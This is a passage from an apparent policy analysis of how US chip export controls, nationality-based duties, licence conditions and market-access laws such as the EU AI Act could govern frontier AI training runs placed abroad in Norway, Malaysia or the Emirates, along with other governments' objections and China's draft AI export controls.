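Even the broadest of the chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), would have allowed the move. The Norwegian company could have bought unlimited chips and rented them to the developer for a training run of any size. The rule limited how many chips an approved US company could place abroad, but this limit did not cover rented chips. Its restrictions on training would have mattered only if the developer had chosen a country outside Tier 1.

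The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers might have alerted officials to a similar run. If the developer had rented a US cloud company's Norwegian site through a Norwegian subsidiary, the provider might have had to report the subsidiary as a foreign customer. But the proposal would have required only a report, and the Bureau of Industry and Security never finalized it.

By late 2026, the developer had even more options. BIS excluded US-headquartered companies from the new licence requirement for Malaysia, so the developer could build its own cluster in Johor as long as its supplier filed the required reports. If it was one of the eight American companies that BIS had named in July, it could also import unlimited chips into the Emirates. These exemptions make sense if officials are worried about diversion to China, but they also make it easier to avoid a domestic safety law.

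The Chinese developer's position changed more. Until November 2026 it could generally rent the Malaysian cluster. If BIS had enforced the diffusion rule, the cluster's TPP of about 1.3 billion would have exceeded Malaysia's basic allocation of 790 million. An approved national operator could have had enough chips, but it would have needed BIS's permission to rent them to a Chinese company for a run of this size. Under the November 2026 rule, the supplier needs a licence because the customer is Chinese and because the data centre is in Malaysia.

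The two runs are about the same size and could produce equally dangerous models. US rules treat the runs differently because BIS designed most of those rules to keep computing power from China. The rules do not by themselves make American companies comply with a domestic safety law.

BIS could write a rule that would stop the run in Norway. It has worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips, and it can treat a new use of chips already abroad as an in-country transfer. It could require a licence to supply or use advanced chips for any run above 10²⁶ operations unless the developer had a US training licence. Congress might have to make clear that BIS may use export controls to enforce a safety law.

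Officials would then have to decide which training runs are acceptable, measure their size and inspect them, as they would under a law on training. Chip controls would help enforce such a law, but officials would still need rules about training. If BIS did not limit the requirement to American developers, it would also have to justify requiring a license for a French company's run in Norway.

### Laws that reach the training directly

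Governments have three main ways to reach a training run abroad. They can impose duties on their own people and companies, attach conditions to the chips or cloud services that the run uses, or regulate access to their market.

| Approach | Who is bound | What the regulator can see | What it can enforce | Likely conflict with other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on its own persons | Citizens and companies, including their conduct abroad | Records and staff at home | Fines, prosecution and orders to stop | Disputes over foreign subsidiaries |
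| Conditions on chips or cloud services | Buyers and operators that accept them | Reports, customer lists and agreed inspections | Fines and loss of future supply | Objections to foreign control of local data centres |
| Market-access rules | Companies that sell in the market, wherever they train | Documents and the model itself | Fines and limits on sale | Complaints of trade discrimination |

Congress could address the Norwegian case most directly by applying the licensing law to any American company that trains a model above the threshold, in any country, and to anyone in the United States who directs such a run. The developer's engineers in San Francisco would then be breaking the law if they started the run without a licence. Regulators could demand the company's plans and computing bills without Norway's help, though they might need that help to inspect the data centre.

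The United States already restricts some of what its citizens and companies do abroad. In October 2022, BIS barred US persons from helping to make certain advanced chips in China without a licence, and within days ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. But the Export Control Reform Act allows such controls only on activities related to a list of subjects, mainly weapons of mass destruction and foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS would probably need new authority from Congress to require licences for training for general safety reasons.

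Companies could try to avoid the duty by using foreign subsidiaries. BIS's definition of a US person includes an American company's foreign branches but not a subsidiary incorporated in Norway. A training law could make the parent responsible for what its subsidiaries do. The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule, which took effect in January 2025, does something similar. It bans certain American investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models using more than 10²⁵ operations, and it requires an American parent to take all reasonable steps to stop foreign companies it controls from making investments that the parent could not make itself.

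Governments are more willing to let another country regulate its own citizens abroad than to let it regulate companies registered in their territory. In 1982, the United States tried to stop American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and foreign companies using American technology, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told companies to fulfil their contracts anyway, and the Reagan administration withdrew the measures after about five months. A dispute over training might be milder, because a host country such as Norway has no obvious reason to require a company to train a particular model. A developer could also move its headquarters abroad, but to escape US control it would have to move enough of its staff and business too, which would cost much more than renting a foreign cluster.

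Conditions on chips reach foreign companies that a nationality rule would miss. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed described data-centre companies that accepted the diffusion rule's terms as "effectively voluntarily subjecting themselves to U.S. extraterritorial jurisdiction" in return for access to advanced AI technology. In future, BIS could write a condition into chip licences that requires the data-centre operator to refuse any training run above 10²⁶ operations unless the customer has a safety licence. A cloud company could repeat that condition in its contracts.

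The US government could attach a condition on training to chip exports only where the buyer needed a licence or another approval, and most buyers in Norway did not need one at the end of 2026. The government would have to bring back a wider licence requirement before it could bargain over training there. If it imposed the condition only on new chips, developers could avoid it by renting older ones.

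Under a market-access rule, the location of the cluster matters much less. The EU AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, including those based and training elsewhere. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose systemic risks. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

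Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models, restricting their sale and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A US developer that wanted European customers would face the same rules whether it trained its model in Norway or Texas.

The EU AI Act does not require a developer to get permission before starting a training run, and it generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that never offers its model in Europe can avoid most of the duties, even if it uses the model to speed up its own research. This is a serious gap if the danger comes from training or internal use. The threat of losing European customers can still influence decisions before release, because a developer won't want to spend hundreds of millions of dollars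 on a model it cannot sell there.

Congress could close much of the Norwegian loophole with a similar law that banned companies from selling a model in the United States unless they had met American safety conditions while training it. Most US developers could not afford to give up their home market, and foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to comply too. The law would be harder to apply to a model whose weights the developer had published abroad, since anyone could download them.

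Market-access rules can also provoke retaliation. In August 2025, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. The US government could therefore use its control over chips to weaken another government's AI law.

### Other governments' objections

A US licence can determine which customers a Malaysian company serves at home, even if Malaysian law permits the service and the government has approved the site. The November rule also exempts American companies, which can put local competitors at a disadvantage.

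The American reply is that nobody is entitled to buy advanced chips and that buyers can decline the terms. This is a good answer when the buyer knows the terms before paying, but it is less persuasive when BIS adds a restriction to chips already in a data centre, as it did in November 2026 for operators that later take on large Chinese customers.

Host governments have reasons to cooperate as well as to object. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export or transship advanced AI chips of US origin. Malaysian officials can stop a shipment at the port, which BIS cannot do. But the permits control chips leaving Malaysia and do not limit what developers train there.

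Pressure from Washington may also encourage countries to look for other suppliers. In the November rule, BIS threatened to downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion and allowed the Secretary of Commerce to add more countries to the five that need licences. Sastry and colleagues say that governing AI through computing power risks decoupling, in which countries build supply chains that avoid the controlled technology. The risk would grow if the United States used its control of chips to decide which safety rules allied developers had to follow.

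China has laws against complying with some foreign restrictions. After BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025, China's commerce ministry said anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be violating China's law against foreign sanctions. A company with business in both countries could therefore face penalties for complying with either government. If Washington used chip rules to enforce safety requirements, Beijing might treat those requirements as foreign sanctions too.

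In October 2026, China proposed controls that resemble the diffusion rule's control on closed models. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreign users could still use one deployed in China through a website, an app or an API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

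ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. BIS repealed its own control on model weights about five weeks after China published the draft.

China's draft could also affect training abroad. A Chinese developer that rents a foreign cluster has to send its training software there or run it there remotely, and Beijing could treat some of that software as controlled technology. The effect will depend on the final list.

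US and Chinese rules could apply to the same data centre. Suppose a Chinese company wants to run a restricted model on 1,000 newly imported H100s in a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor. The company might need Beijing's permission to send the weights, and the data centre's supplier would need a US licence to deliver the chips. Malaysia's government would have no formal role in either decision.
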